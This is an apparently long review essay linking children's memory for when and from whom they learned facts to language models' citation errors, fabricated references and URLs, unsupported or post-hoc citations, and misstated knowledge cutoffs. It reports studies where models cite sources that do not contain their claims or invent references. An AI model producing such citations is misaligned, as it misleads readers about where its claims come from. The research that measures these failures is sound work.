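Judging how long ago something happened is easier, because even young children have some sense of how old a memory is. In *The effects of elapsed time and retrieval on young children's judgments* (1998), 162 children averaging nearly five years old placed cards for their birthday, summer and four holidays along a line to show how long ago each had been. They judged older events to be further in the past, up to about five months, but did not clearly distinguish between events older than that.

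Reminding children of some events beforehand did not make those events seem more recent, as it should have if children judge how long ago an event happened by how weak the memory is. The children probably could not have described what they relied on. Friedman (2007), in *The Development of Temporal Metamemory*, reports that children use impressions of distance in time well before they know that people use them. Similarly, some three- to five-year-olds rely on a source correctly before they can name it.

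Four-year-olds are not always good at judging how long ago things happened, however. In *Young Children's Memory for the Times of Personal Past Events* (2013), parents kept records of unusual events in their children's lives over four months. Six- and eight-year-olds could say which of two events had come first, but four-year-olds could not. Birthdays and Christmas may be easier to compare because families talk about them often.

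Six-year-olds still have trouble judging when events happened within a single story. Frisoni, Pedale and colleagues (2026), in *The Development of Temporal Memory for Complex Events*, showed an eleven-minute *Robin Hood* cartoon to 36 six-year-olds, 45 ten-year-olds and 26 young adults. They then played two-second clips and asked where each belonged on a line representing the whole episode. Six-year-olds tended to place clips too near the middle, while ten-year-olds were almost as accurate as adults. The task required no knowledge of months or seasons, so a poor grasp of the calendar cannot be the only reason young children locate events badly.

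### Asking the question differently

Given these findings, children in the early experiments may have known more about their learning than the questions revealed. Tang, Bartsch and Nunez (2007) taught new things to children aged four to six. The researchers then asked either whether the children had known something yesterday, which they classed as a question about location in time, or which of two things the children had known longer, which they classed as a question about distance. Tang and Bartsch (2012) did the same with four- and five-year-olds. In both studies, children's performance differed greatly between the two kinds of question.

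| Study | Correct on distance questions | Correct on location questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tang, Bartsch and Nunez (2007) | 81% | 44% |
| Tang and Bartsch (2012) | 83% | 35% |

But the two kinds of question also differed in format. The location questions were yes-or-no questions whose correct answer was always "no", whereas the distance questions offered two options. Earlier research had shown that three- to five-year-olds answer two-option questions more accurately than yes-or-no questions. Children who tend to say "yes" would have done badly on the location questions whatever they remembered.

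A tendency to say "yes" cannot explain all the results, because the children in the 2007 study also answered a yes-or-no question about a sticker they had just received. When asked whether they had the sticker yesterday, 71 per cent of four-year-olds and 88 per cent of five-year-olds correctly said no. The 1994 study asked children to choose between two options, and most still chose the wrong one.

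Tang and colleagues (2016) removed the difference in format in two experiments with 55 children aged three to five. In each of two sessions a week apart, the children learned an animal fact and a movement, coloured a picture of the animal and posed for a photograph of the movement. A few minutes after the second session, an interviewer asked "Which did you learn before today?" about two of the facts or movements, and "Which did you learn a longer time ago?" about the same two. She asked matching questions about the pictures and photographs. The correct answer was always the item from the previous week, so the questions differed only by a few words.

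The children answered two questions of each kind, so guessing would give an average score of 1 out of 2. In the first experiment, they averaged 1.53 on distance questions about learning and 1.00 on location questions, but the wording made no difference for the pictures and photographs. In the second, they averaged 1.25 on distance questions and 0.87 on location questions, with learning and physical events combined. Both differences were only just statistically significant. Judging from the statistics, the main analysis of the first experiment seems to have included only 19 of its 26 children.

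This is reasonable evidence that distance questions are easier, but the advantage is smaller than in the earlier studies. The scores were about 77% against 50% in the first experiment and 63% against 44% in the second. The yes-or-no format may explain some of the larger gap in the 2007 and 2012 studies, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

The reason distance questions are easier is less clear. A child who believes she has always known both facts cannot answer "Which did you learn before today?", since both would qualify, but she can still choose the one that feels older. The "always knew it" error could therefore lower her score on location questions even if she understood them. But children also guessed when asked which picture they had coloured before today, and they can hardly have believed that they had always coloured both, so some of them probably had trouble with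 "before today".

Distance questions do not reliably avoid the error either. According to the National Science Foundation's summary of a later research grant to Taylor, young children had difficulty saying whether they had known the colour name "green" longer than "chartreuse", which they had learned a minute earlier. An impression of how long ago they learned each word should have made this question easy.

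### From remembering to knowing

Adults also lose track of when they learned things, but usually more slowly. A psychology student may at first remember the lecture in which she heard about an experiment, but a year later just know the result. Psychologists call this the remember-to-know shift. The fact passes from episodic memory, the memory for particular events, into semantic memory, general knowledge not tied to a time or place.

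If this shift happened within minutes in young children, they would keep a new fact but lose the memory of being taught it, which would explain why they say they have always known it. Tang and colleagues argue against this explanation because children were no worse at saying when they had learned something than when they had coloured or posed, and colouring and posing never turn into general knowledge. Earlier studies had found physical events easier to date, but the event in those studies was getting a present, which the child still had when questioned. Tang and colleagues' argument is a little weak because children were close to guessing on several questions, and two kinds of event can look equally well remembered when children date both badly.

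Children's own accounts of learning are better evidence. In *I Remember When I Learned That!*, Bemis, Leichtman and Pillemer (2011) asked 80 four- to nine-year-olds questions about mathematics, science and social studies, and asked whether they remembered the moment they learned each answer. Children described such a moment in about a third of their responses. Four- and five-year-olds did so in a quarter of theirs, mostly for things they had learned months before. Since these were everyday events, some of the memories may have been wrong or invented.

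Staged lessons make such memories easier to check. Two or three days after the lessons, 73 per cent of the four- and five-year-olds in *I Remember When You Taught Me That!* reported at least one episodic memory of learning, though such memories made up only 28 per cent of responses. Children who recalled more about the lessons also answered more of the factual questions correctly, which suggests that their memory of the facts was still tied to their memory of the lessons. Bemis's dissertation reports that 58 of the 60 children did a version of the 1994 task two weeks after the interview. Their performance was not closely related to how well they remembered the lessons, so a child may remember a lesson and still say that she has long known what it taught her.

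Children's errors immediately after a lesson therefore seem to come mostly from how they interpret the question and what they infer about their own knowledge. Forgetting does not explain these errors well, because five-year-olds can report their learning more accurately after two or three days than straight away. But better wording alone does not solve the problem. Even with distance questions, children in the first of the 2016 experiments got nearly a quarter of their answers about learning wrong, and those in the second got more than a third of all their answers wrong. Memory matters more after weeks and months, when children often no longer remember the details that would help them date an event.

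## How often do language models credit the wrong source?

In experiments with children, the researcher stages the lesson and so knows the right answer to "Who taught you that?" Usually nobody knows which documents a language model learned a fact from, so most researchers check the references that models write. They can check whether the cited work exists, whether details such as its authors and year are right, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it.

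A reference can pass some of these checks and fail others. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on twenty computer science topics and did not let it search. GPT-4.1 cited a real paper by Lewis and others, "Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks", but placed it in a 2023 journal when it had appeared in conference proceedings in 2020. GPT-4.1 also got the volume, pages and last author wrong.

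Suppose GPT-4.1 had cited this paper for the claim that a language model can draw on retrieved passages when answering a question. The paper supports that claim, but GPT-4.1 had no copy of it in its context, so both the claim and the reference would have come from its weights. The reference would meet the criteria for existence and support but not those for details and use.

### References written from memory

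In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. A program looked up all 69,557 references in three databases and scored each match from 0 to 100, with the title counting for 60 per cent and the authors and year for 20 per cent each. References scoring below 80 counted as unverified, including 11.4 per cent of GPT-5-mini's and 56.8 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's.

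A real paper can score below 80 because the model garbled its title or authors, so these figures combine invented papers with real ones cited incorrectly. When Naser lowered the threshold to 65, Haiku's rate fell to 22.8 per cent, and the rate for all ten models combined fell from about 42 to 17 per cent. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, a web search check found that 71 were real.

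*GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) checked only titles. Thirteen models listed papers in 40 areas of computer science, and a reference counted as invalid if no real paper had the same title, give or take a word or two. The share of invalid references ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. It was 21.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9 per cent for GPT-5 and 59.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models could search online in half of the conditions, but this made no consistent difference. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and confirmed that 392 were invalid.

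Oddly, GPT-5 did much worse in Xu and colleagues' study than the smaller GPT-5-mini did in Naser's audit. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time. In Naser's audit, GPT-5-mini gave only about half as many references as most other models, and may have stopped once it ran out of papers it could recall well. Error rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model. Newer models are also not always better. GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5.

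Language models are most likely to err when citing recent papers. Xu and colleagues found that 27.6 per cent of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8 per cent of those dated 2025. All ten models Naser tested also did worse when asked for "recent and influential" papers than for "seminal and foundational" ones. The reported error rates of 74.1 and 55.0 per cent cannot be right for the whole audit, since both are well above the overall rate of 42 per cent, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

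### Why famous papers come out right

A famous paper appears in many reference lists, blog posts and course pages, so a model is trained on its title and authors many times. Niimi used citation counts as a rough measure of this repetition. Of GPT-4.1's 100 references, 15 were entirely right, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Among the real papers, the similarity between GPT-4.1's reference and the correct one rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (a correlation of 0.75), so going from 10 to 100 citations helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

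Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

similarity = 1 / (1 + exp(2.36 − 0.523 ln c))

Here c is the number of citations, and similarity runs from 0 for the worst reference to 1 for the best. The curve reaches a similarity of 0.5 at about 90 citations. Niimi interprets this as the point where GPT-4.1 begins to recall particular papers instead of making up plausible ones. Niimi puts near-perfect recall at 1,248 citations, the lowest count in the group of references that were almost word for word correct.

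That higher threshold is doubtful. The fitted curve reaches only about 0.80 at 1,248 citations, and GPT-4.1 got the paper by Lewis and others badly wrong even though it had 12,218. The general pattern is more convincing than either threshold, because both come from one model and 100 references in one field.

Some details also need more repetition than others. GPT-4.1's accuracy on titles and first authors improved at fairly low citation counts, but it got journals and co-authors mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. This makes sense because people who discuss a paper often give its title and first author but rarely its journal.

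The year did not follow the pattern, since GPT-4.1 was no more likely to get it right for famous papers than for obscure ones. Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when the topic was popular. A simpler explanation may be that it copied the year from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and showed 2023 as the year in a sample entry. All four of the faulty references that Niimi prints beside the correct ones are dated 2023.

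If models recall real references and compose false ones afresh, the real ones should also recur more often. In Naser's audit, 88.9 per cent of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs were real, against 28.6 per cent of those it gave only once. Xu and colleagues likewise found that valid references recurred more often than invalid ones.

### False references in published papers

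Some of these references end up in research papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. A database may lack a real title, so they counted only the rise in unmatched titles since before chatbots. By August 2025 this excess was 0.21 per cent of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology papers awaiting review, and 1.91 per cent on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. Assuming the trend continued to December, they estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

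These rates are far below those in the audits, presumably because authors write many references without a model and remove some of the false ones. Peer review seems to remove few of these. In bioRxiv papers that later appeared in journals, 85.3 per cent of the unmatched references remained in the published version.

The method cannot identify which references a model invented, and people make such errors too. Xu and colleagues found the same faulty reference in 16 papers, whose authors had probably copied it from each other or from the same place.

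### What search does and does not fix

Models with search still give some web addresses that appear to be fabricated, although being able to copy a reference instead of recalling it ought to prevent most errors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked the web addresses that ten commercial systems gave as sources. They counted an address as fabricated if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this definition, between 3.0 and 13.3 per cent of addresses were fabricated.

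Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate. Google's deep research agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, had the highest. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of only 3.5 per cent, so long reports don't have to contain many false addresses. Most of its dead links were to pages that had once existed. By contrast, the archive had no copies of the dead pages cited by four of OpenAI's simpler search models, which suggests that these models made up the addresses. But the archive is incomplete, so some of the pages may have existed.

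Language models can get the details of a reference wrong even when the user supplies the title. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. With search on, the models got 83.6 per cent of the details right, but only 50.9 per cent of the references were entirely right. The models left out 10.1 per cent of the details, invented 1.8 per cent and took 1.0 per cent from a different paper or the wrong version of the same one. The remaining 3.5 per cent were partly right.

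Accuracy was 92.7 per cent for highly cited papers and 65.0 per cent for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on their weights even when they can search. This probably explains part of the gap, since GPT-5 skipped the search for 12 per cent of the highly cited papers and still did well on them. But highly cited papers are also easier to find online and have more complete records, so better search results could produce the same gap.

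### Whether the source supports the claim

A correct reference is little use if the source doesn't contain the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports answering 130 research questions. They tested whether each link opened and used a language model to judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

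| Model | Link opens | Right topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |

GPT-5.4's sources supported fewer than half of its claims, though a reader who only clicked on the links would think it the most reliable model here. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues think that models mix up facts from different pages when they have to combine many of them.

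The scores may be too harsh. A link at the end of a passage counted as the source for all the uncited sentences before it, though the model may have meant it only for the last one. The judge also marked a fact as unsupported when unsure. These rules were the same at every search limit, so they explain the fall only if more searching led to longer passages between links.

Journalists have found similar problems in ordinary chatbot answers. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), staff at 22 public broadcasters rated answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. DW, one of the broadcasters, reports that 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* explains that this figure includes missing and misleading attributions as well as incorrect ones. The share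 that credited the wrong source must therefore be smaller. The assistants seem to be improving. The EBU and BBC report that, on the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 per cent in an earlier study to 37 per cent in this one.

Other benchmarks test whether a model can name the source of a claim, much as an experimenter asks a child who taught her a fact. In CiteME, from 2024, the model has to name the paper that a sentence cites. Onweller and colleagues report that language models named the right paper 4 to 18 per cent of the time, but that CiteGuard, a 2025 system that looks papers up, reached 68 per cent. The early scores are therefore a poor guide to what systems with search can do.

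A source that supports a claim may still be wrong. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, finds no benchmark that traces a claim to its citation and then to the passage, and also tests whether the source is reliable.

### Whether the model used the source

A document can support an answer that came from the model's weights, so researchers can't tell which source the model used just by checking the citation against the document. They also have to change the context and see whether the citation changes.

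In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They gave it a question and five passages and told it to end every sentence with one citation. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited and asked the same question again.

When the researchers asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, for example, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in its context.

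The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of claims in three question sets that used Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9 per cent in a set that used other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better overall.

Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, meaning that the model did not use the passage it cited. Their experiment measures how often four copied words can change which passage the model cites, but this does not quite show that the citations were unfaithful. The model may well have used the passage about Ledger the first time, and it may even have used the cartoon summary the second time, since that now contained most of the answer. A citation that did not change could also have been added afterwards to an answer from the model's weights.

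The experiment shows that matching words can be enough to make a model cite a source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced citation decisions inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and similarly found that they depend heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. Larger models may rely on better cues, but neither study tested one.

### Sorting the errors as researchers sort children's

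When children are asked "How do you know?", they have to say where they learned something. The only equivalent tests for language models check whether a model used the source it cites. Other tests check only the reference itself, so the error rates of children and models are not comparable, though the kinds of error may be.

Riggins distinguished between children who named the wrong teacher in the video and those who named someone outside it, such as a parent. Models' citation errors can be sorted in a similar way. A model may name the wrong real source, blend several sources, or name one that never existed.

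Child tasks test whether children credit a real but wrong source. A child who says the puppet taught them a fact they learned from the woman makes this error, and so does a model that puts a paper in the wrong journal. The journals that models confuse are often closely related. Rao and Callison-Burch found models giving *Physical Review A* in place of *Physical Review Letters*, and *JCO Oncology Practice* in place of the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*.

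Lindsay, Johnson and Kwon compared similar speakers with dissimilar ones and showed that children, too, confuse similar sources more easily. Rao and Callison-Burch only listed the confusions they came across. Similarity probably caused those errors, but the list isn't enough to show that it did.

When a child says her mother taught her a fact that she actually learned from the video, she names a real source, but the lesson she describes never took place. The closest error in a model is linking to a real page on the right topic that doesn't contain the claim. If Onweller and colleagues' scores are even roughly right, this is one of the most common errors that models with search make.

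Language models sometimes blend several sources into one reference, an error that is harder to find in children. Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of sorting customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One reference it produced seems to take some of its authors from one real paper, the start of its title from another and its journal from a third. The parts can also come from the prompt. When Xu and colleagues asked Grok 4 Fast for papers on artificial intelligence, every reference was invalid, and the model had made most of them by combining parts of the example papers it was given.

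In the task used by Sluzenski and colleagues, a child may remember an animal and a background but pair them wrongly. This error resembles a blended reference, because all the parts are real and only the combination is false. It cannot occur when a child has to choose between a woman and a clownfish puppet. The causes of the children's errors and the models' errors may still differ. The children probably formed weak links between things they had seen together, while a model that fails to reproduce a title can continue with words that are common in such titles.

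It is hard to say how often models invent a source outright. Naser scored each unverified reference by how closely it matched a real one. The score was between 65 and 79 for 58.3 per cent of them, between 50 and 64 for 31 per cent, and between 30 and 49 for 4.7 per cent. The other 6.0 per cent resembled nothing in the databases. Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references instead of inventing new ones.

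That is convincing for references that scored 65 or more, since nearly all those in the sample were real, but less convincing for the 31 per cent that scored lower. Titles in the same field share many words, so an invented title will often resemble a real one by chance. When Naser checked 75 references that scored below 65, only 8 were real.

In most of the child tasks, children choose from a few answers, none of which is an invented source. Drummey and Newcombe let children name anyone, so a child could have made up a teacher, but their scoring would presumably have grouped that child with one who named her mother.

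The form of the answer also affects source errors. A child usually picks a source from the people she knows, but a reference has slots for authors, title, journal and year, which anyone who knows the format can fill with something invented. Models tend to fill them with likely candidates. Zhao and colleagues found that when a non-existent reference names real scientists, those scientists have published 68.8 per cent more than scientists named in comparable real references.

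The answers a task allows can also change the errors, as the "just knew" option did for children. Xu and colleagues required a fixed number of references, which pushes a model to continue after it runs out of papers it can recall. Models in Rao and Callison-Burch's test could leave details out, and did so over five times as often as they invented them. However, when Niimi told GPT-4.1 to leave a field empty if it was unsure, the model still supplied many wrong years and page numbers.

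## Why do language models misdate facts and misstate where their knowledge ends?

Language models misdate more than the papers they cite. They may give the wrong year for an event, repeat outdated advice, or name the wrong month when a user asks how recent their knowledge is. These errors involve different dates, which are easy to confuse.

### Three dates for one fact

According to the 1921 British census, Sir Arthur Conan Doyle appeared to be holding a séance. News outlets reported this in January 2022. Suppose a company trains a model on one of those articles in the spring of 2024. The event dates from 1921, the article from 2022, and the model's learning from 2024.

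An article usually includes the date of the event it describes and often its publication date, but it cannot include the date when a model will be trained on it. A model could get that date only from other text, or perhaps from a trace that training leaves in its weights.

A model's knowledge cutoff depends on when people wrote its training documents. A model trained only on text from before 2022 may know a lot about Conan Doyle's life in 1921, but not what newspapers learned in 2022 from the 1921 census. A question about 1921 can therefore test whether a model has seen text from 2022.

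### Right answers with wrong dates

Most tests of factual knowledge check only the answer, so they miss cases where a model gives the right answer but the wrong date. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked both in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs*. They generated questions from databases that list, for example, when each country's leaders took and left office, and told models to state the dates they relied on. One model correctly named the current Swedish monarch but got the start of his reign wrong.

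Eight models answered an average of 56.9 per cent of Wikipedia-based questions correctly, but gave both the right answer and the right dates only 35.2 per cent of the time. More than a third of the right answers therefore came with a wrong date. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better. These errors are not quite failures of source memory, because the date a king's reign began, for example, is a fact about the king rather than about when anyone learned his name.

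Dates matter more when the right answer changes over time. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about what had changed. The options included the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong ones and "I don't know". They then changed the year in the question so that the superseded recommendation became the right answer.

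Each model was between 25 and 54 per cent as accurate on superseded guidance as on current guidance. In one comparison, GPT-5 correctly answered 79.7 per cent of questions about current guidance and 37.7 per cent of those about superseded guidance. One set of search tools raised these scores to 85.3 and 51.9 per cent. Another raised the score on superseded guidance to 43.6 per cent but slightly lowered the score on current guidance.

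Guan and colleagues also asked models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5's answers did this in 3.64 per cent of cases and followed no coherent pattern in 78.18 per cent. Judging by these percentages, there were probably only 55 cases and GPT-5 got two right, so the exact rate is uncertain, but it is clearly low.

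Guan and colleagues suggest that training may make models forget older guidance. A model could also retain the older guidance but answer without accounting for the year in the question, especially if it has been fine-tuned to give current medical advice.

Some evidence suggests that models can fail to use dates they know. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) selected 900 historical events that Llama-3.3-70B could date correctly. They told the model to act as if its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 89.5 per cent when the model first had to restate the assigned cutoff and recall a relevant fact with its year.

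Missing knowledge cannot explain these errors, since the model had learned every date. The task is strange, though, because it requires the model to deny something true, which its training probably discourages.

### Finding where accuracy drops

Researchers can find out where a model's knowledge ends by asking it about events from successive weeks and seeing when its answers get worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. A language model drafted some 8,400 questions from news articles, and the researchers kept those that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. For example, they kept a question about who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024 but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

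Each model had to answer briefly or write "I don't know". Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the correct one. Its scores agreed closely with two people's scores on a sample of 500 questions.

Pęzik and colleagues then put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT to find where the average changed. PELT divides the series into segments and looks for the division with the lowest total cost. In its common form for detecting changes in an average, the cost is

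cost = Σ (score − average of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks

Each extra break improves the fit to the scores but adds a penalty, so the algorithm keeps a break only if the average score changes enough to outweigh the penalty. The researchers compared the breaks with the cutoff each developer had declared and the cutoff each model gave when prompted.

| Model | Breaks in accuracy | Declared by developer | Given by the model |
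|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024, January 2025 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2023 | July 2024 | September 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023, December 2024 | January 2025 | April 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | February 2023, May 2024 | August 2024 | November 2023 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | February 2023, July 2024 | none | November 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

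xAI declared a cutoff for Grok-4 that fits the benchmark well, but the model itself gave a date about a year too early. (Pęzik and colleagues' overview of all the models has October 2023 instead of November.) GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, made a larger error. Its accuracy fell ten months before its declared cutoff, and the date it gave was two years before that drop. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave a date that was too late.

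### Partial cutoffs and refusals

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell in two steps, averaging 1.25 out of 2 on news from before February 2023, 0.93 on news from then until December 2024, and 0.05 on later news. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different phases of training. Anthropic might, for instance, have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller amount of newer text.

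But eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have their first break on either 19 or 26 February 2023. So many developers are unlikely to have ended a training phase at the same time. The questions may have become harder around then, or the web data that many developers use may have contained less text about later events.

Refusals also complicate the measure, because a model that could answer correctly but writes "I don't know" scores as badly as one that couldn't. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 28.7 per cent of the questions even in its best period, and 95.1 per cent in the last. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, refused only 12.6 per cent after its break and mostly gave wrong answers. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately because a fall in accuracy can reflect less knowledge, a greater tendency to refuse, or both.

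Some models deny knowing about anything that happened after their stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o does this, giving October 2023 as its cutoff. The paper also warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, avoided the problem by making models choose an answer. They used 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as the inflation rate in June 2023. In one version, the model picked from three or four answers. In another, each answer appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. When measuring knowledge, the researchers left out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's, so a model that guessed would score about 27 per cent.

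GPT-5 got 76 per cent of these questions right, but marked only 38 per cent of the full set as known. For example, it marked Intel's closing share price for January 2021 as unknown, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a guess. Of the facts it marked as unknown, it got 75 per cent right when they dated from before its measured cutoff and 33 per cent right when they dated from after it. An "I don't know" from GPT-5 is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the information.

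Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell to roughly chance for economic facts dated after mid-2021, but it still reported knowing those dated up to early 2023. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, its accuracy on news did not drop until February 2023, and it dropped again that September. A single cutoff cannot describe both results, since the model had evidently learned some news from 2022 but few of that year's share prices and exchange rates.

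### Models from 2026

Newer models show similar gaps between official and measured cutoffs. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, gave models only a date and repeatedly asked which way the market had moved. A model's measured cutoff was the last month for which it recalled an outcome in more than a tenth of its answers. Among the seven models with both a measurable cutoff and an official one, the measured cutoff was earlier for five, the same for one, and a month later for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.5's knowledge seemed to end in June 2025, six months before its official cutoff.

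Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, one for when their reliable knowledge ends and one for when their training data end. Claude Sonnet 5's measured cutoff was three months before even the "reliable" date of January 2026. Some of these gaps may arise because models decline to answer, not because they lack the knowledge, since Jia's measure depends on how often a model offers an outcome at all. Making the models' answers less random also moved one measured cutoff by four months.

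For models from late 2026, developers state knowledge cutoffs later than the period the benchmarks cover. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) lists a stated cutoff of June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The questions on *LLMLagBench*'s public leaderboard stop in 2025, so they cannot show whether these models' knowledge reaches that date. A model may also need more than one cutoff date. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data extend to September 2025, but the data from later training stages extend to May 2026.

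### Old pages in new data

A model's knowledge can end before its declared cutoff because newly collected data contain a lot of old text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Dated Data* with early open models whose training data they could inspect. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. They called the month with the lowest perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

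The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff was in mid-2019. More than 80 per cent of the Wikipedia pages in its data were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public web archive whose new releases still contain many old pages. The programs developers used to remove duplicates missed copies that differed by only a few words or spaces, so some outdated versions appeared many times.

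Repeated data can also make a model's effective cutoff later. The training data for the model Pythia included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020, and its effective cutoff was exactly that month. When the developers removed the duplicates, the effective cutoff became earlier.

Training data also contains less about recent events, because people keep writing about an event for years. A model trained soon after an event is trained on only the first reports. This may be why Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current guidelines declined gradually with the year of the guideline instead of dropping sharply at the cutoff. A model that estimated its cutoff from where its knowledge became sparse would therefore tend to give too early a date.

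### Why models repeat "September 2021"

GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its knowledge cutoff, but its accuracy held up for another two years, so a lack of knowledge about later events does not explain its answer. September 2021 is the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 also gave that date, as did Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in some of its answers. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-120B overly cautious, or that the model is poor at assessing its own knowledge. Neither suggestion explains why models from different developers gave the same month.

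A language model that misstates its knowledge cutoff seems likely to have copied an earlier model's date. When a company collects pretraining data, nobody has published the new model's cutoff, so any cutoffs in the data belong to earlier models. The web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT gave September 2021 as its cutoff. Developers also sometimes fine-tune models on answers written by older ones, which may include the same date. To give its own cutoff correctly, a model usually has to learn it in fine-tuning, read it in its instructions, or work it out from what it knows.

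The closest experimental evidence concerns which year models treat as current, rather than their knowledge cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year directly and also had them continue phrases such as "In 1960 there". Continuing with "was" or "were" implies that the year is past, while "is", "are" or "will" implies that it is present or future. They took the first year for which the past tense became less likely as the model's implied current year.

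In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method was off by 2.71 years, but the comparison is a little unfair because that method was meant to find which version of Wikipedia a model predicted best.

Direct questions worked much less well before fine-tuning. OLMo2-1B, a small open model, gave years that varied widely with the wording and averaged 2011. After fine-tuning, it consistently answered 2023. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with every year in the examples shifted by a fixed amount. When they added 200 years, the model answered 2223, but its verb tenses still implied 2022. In eight such experiments, the stated year was always within a year of the target, but the tenses shifted to match only when the target was a few years or decades in the future.

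Instructions had a similar effect. When OLMo2-1B was told the year after some training with dated instructions, its stated year changed correctly 94.6 per cent of the time, but its implied year did so only 1.7 per cent of the time. Results varied among larger models, and in one the implied year followed the instructions about half the time.

### A judgement or a learned sentence?

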